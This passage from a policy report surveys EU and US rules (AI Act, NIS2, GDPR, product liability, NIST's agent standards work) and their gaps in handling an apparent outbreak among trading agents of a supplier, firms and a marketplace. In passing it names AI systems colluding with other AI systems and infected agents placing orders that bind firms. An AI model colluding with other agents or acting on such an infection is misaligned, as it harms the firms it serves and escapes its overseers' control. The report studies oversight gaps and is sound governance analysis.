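| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models | Requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Does not apply to the supplier, firms or marketplace unless they provide such a model |
| EU cybersecurity directive NIS2, through national laws | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including online marketplaces | Requires them to manage cyber risks, including those from direct suppliers, and warn authorities of significant incidents within 24 hours | Sets no fixed deadline for warning customers |
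| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Organisations that control personal data | Requires them to report most personal data breaches to a regulator within 72 hours | Does not apply if the infection exposes only prices |
| EU Product Liability Directive (2024) | Makers of products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Lets people claim compensation for harm caused by defects | Does not cover the firms' business losses |
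| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, in nearly all US states | Parties that agree to do business electronically | Recognises contracts formed by software without human review | An order caused by the infection may still bind the firm |

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers can use the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply, or do so in other ways. The European Commission states that the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers covered by Article 55.

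That chapter lists collusion and poor coordination with other AI systems among the possible sources of risk. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025) described the code as the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of multi-agent interactions. The code can lead a provider to test how its model behaves around other agents, but the provider may never see the supplier's quotes, and the code does not give it authority over the marketplace.

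The code's reporting deadlines are also too long to help contain an outbreak. The law firm BCLP says signatories must notify the EU's AI Office within two days if a model causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. These reports can help regulators investigate, but the three firms would need a warning within minutes.

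In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports that NIST sought information on agent security and comments on a paper about identity and authorisation. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the identity work may lead to a demonstration of how existing access standards can apply to agents. NIST's work is not binding, but Pillsbury notes that its frameworks often influence regulators' expectations and purchasing requirements. A large customer could therefore require a supplier, by contract, to follow NIST's guidance. The practices for agent incidents that three US agencies published in October 2026 are also voluntary.

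European standards are still in development. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz wrote in 2025 that a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC would produce standards to replace the EU code by 2027. The internet drafts on agent identity and delegation remain proposals. MCP and A2A are published standards, but they are voluntary unless a contract requires them.

None of these standards includes a way to halt agents across platforms. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues reported that no standards body had brought operators together to develop one.
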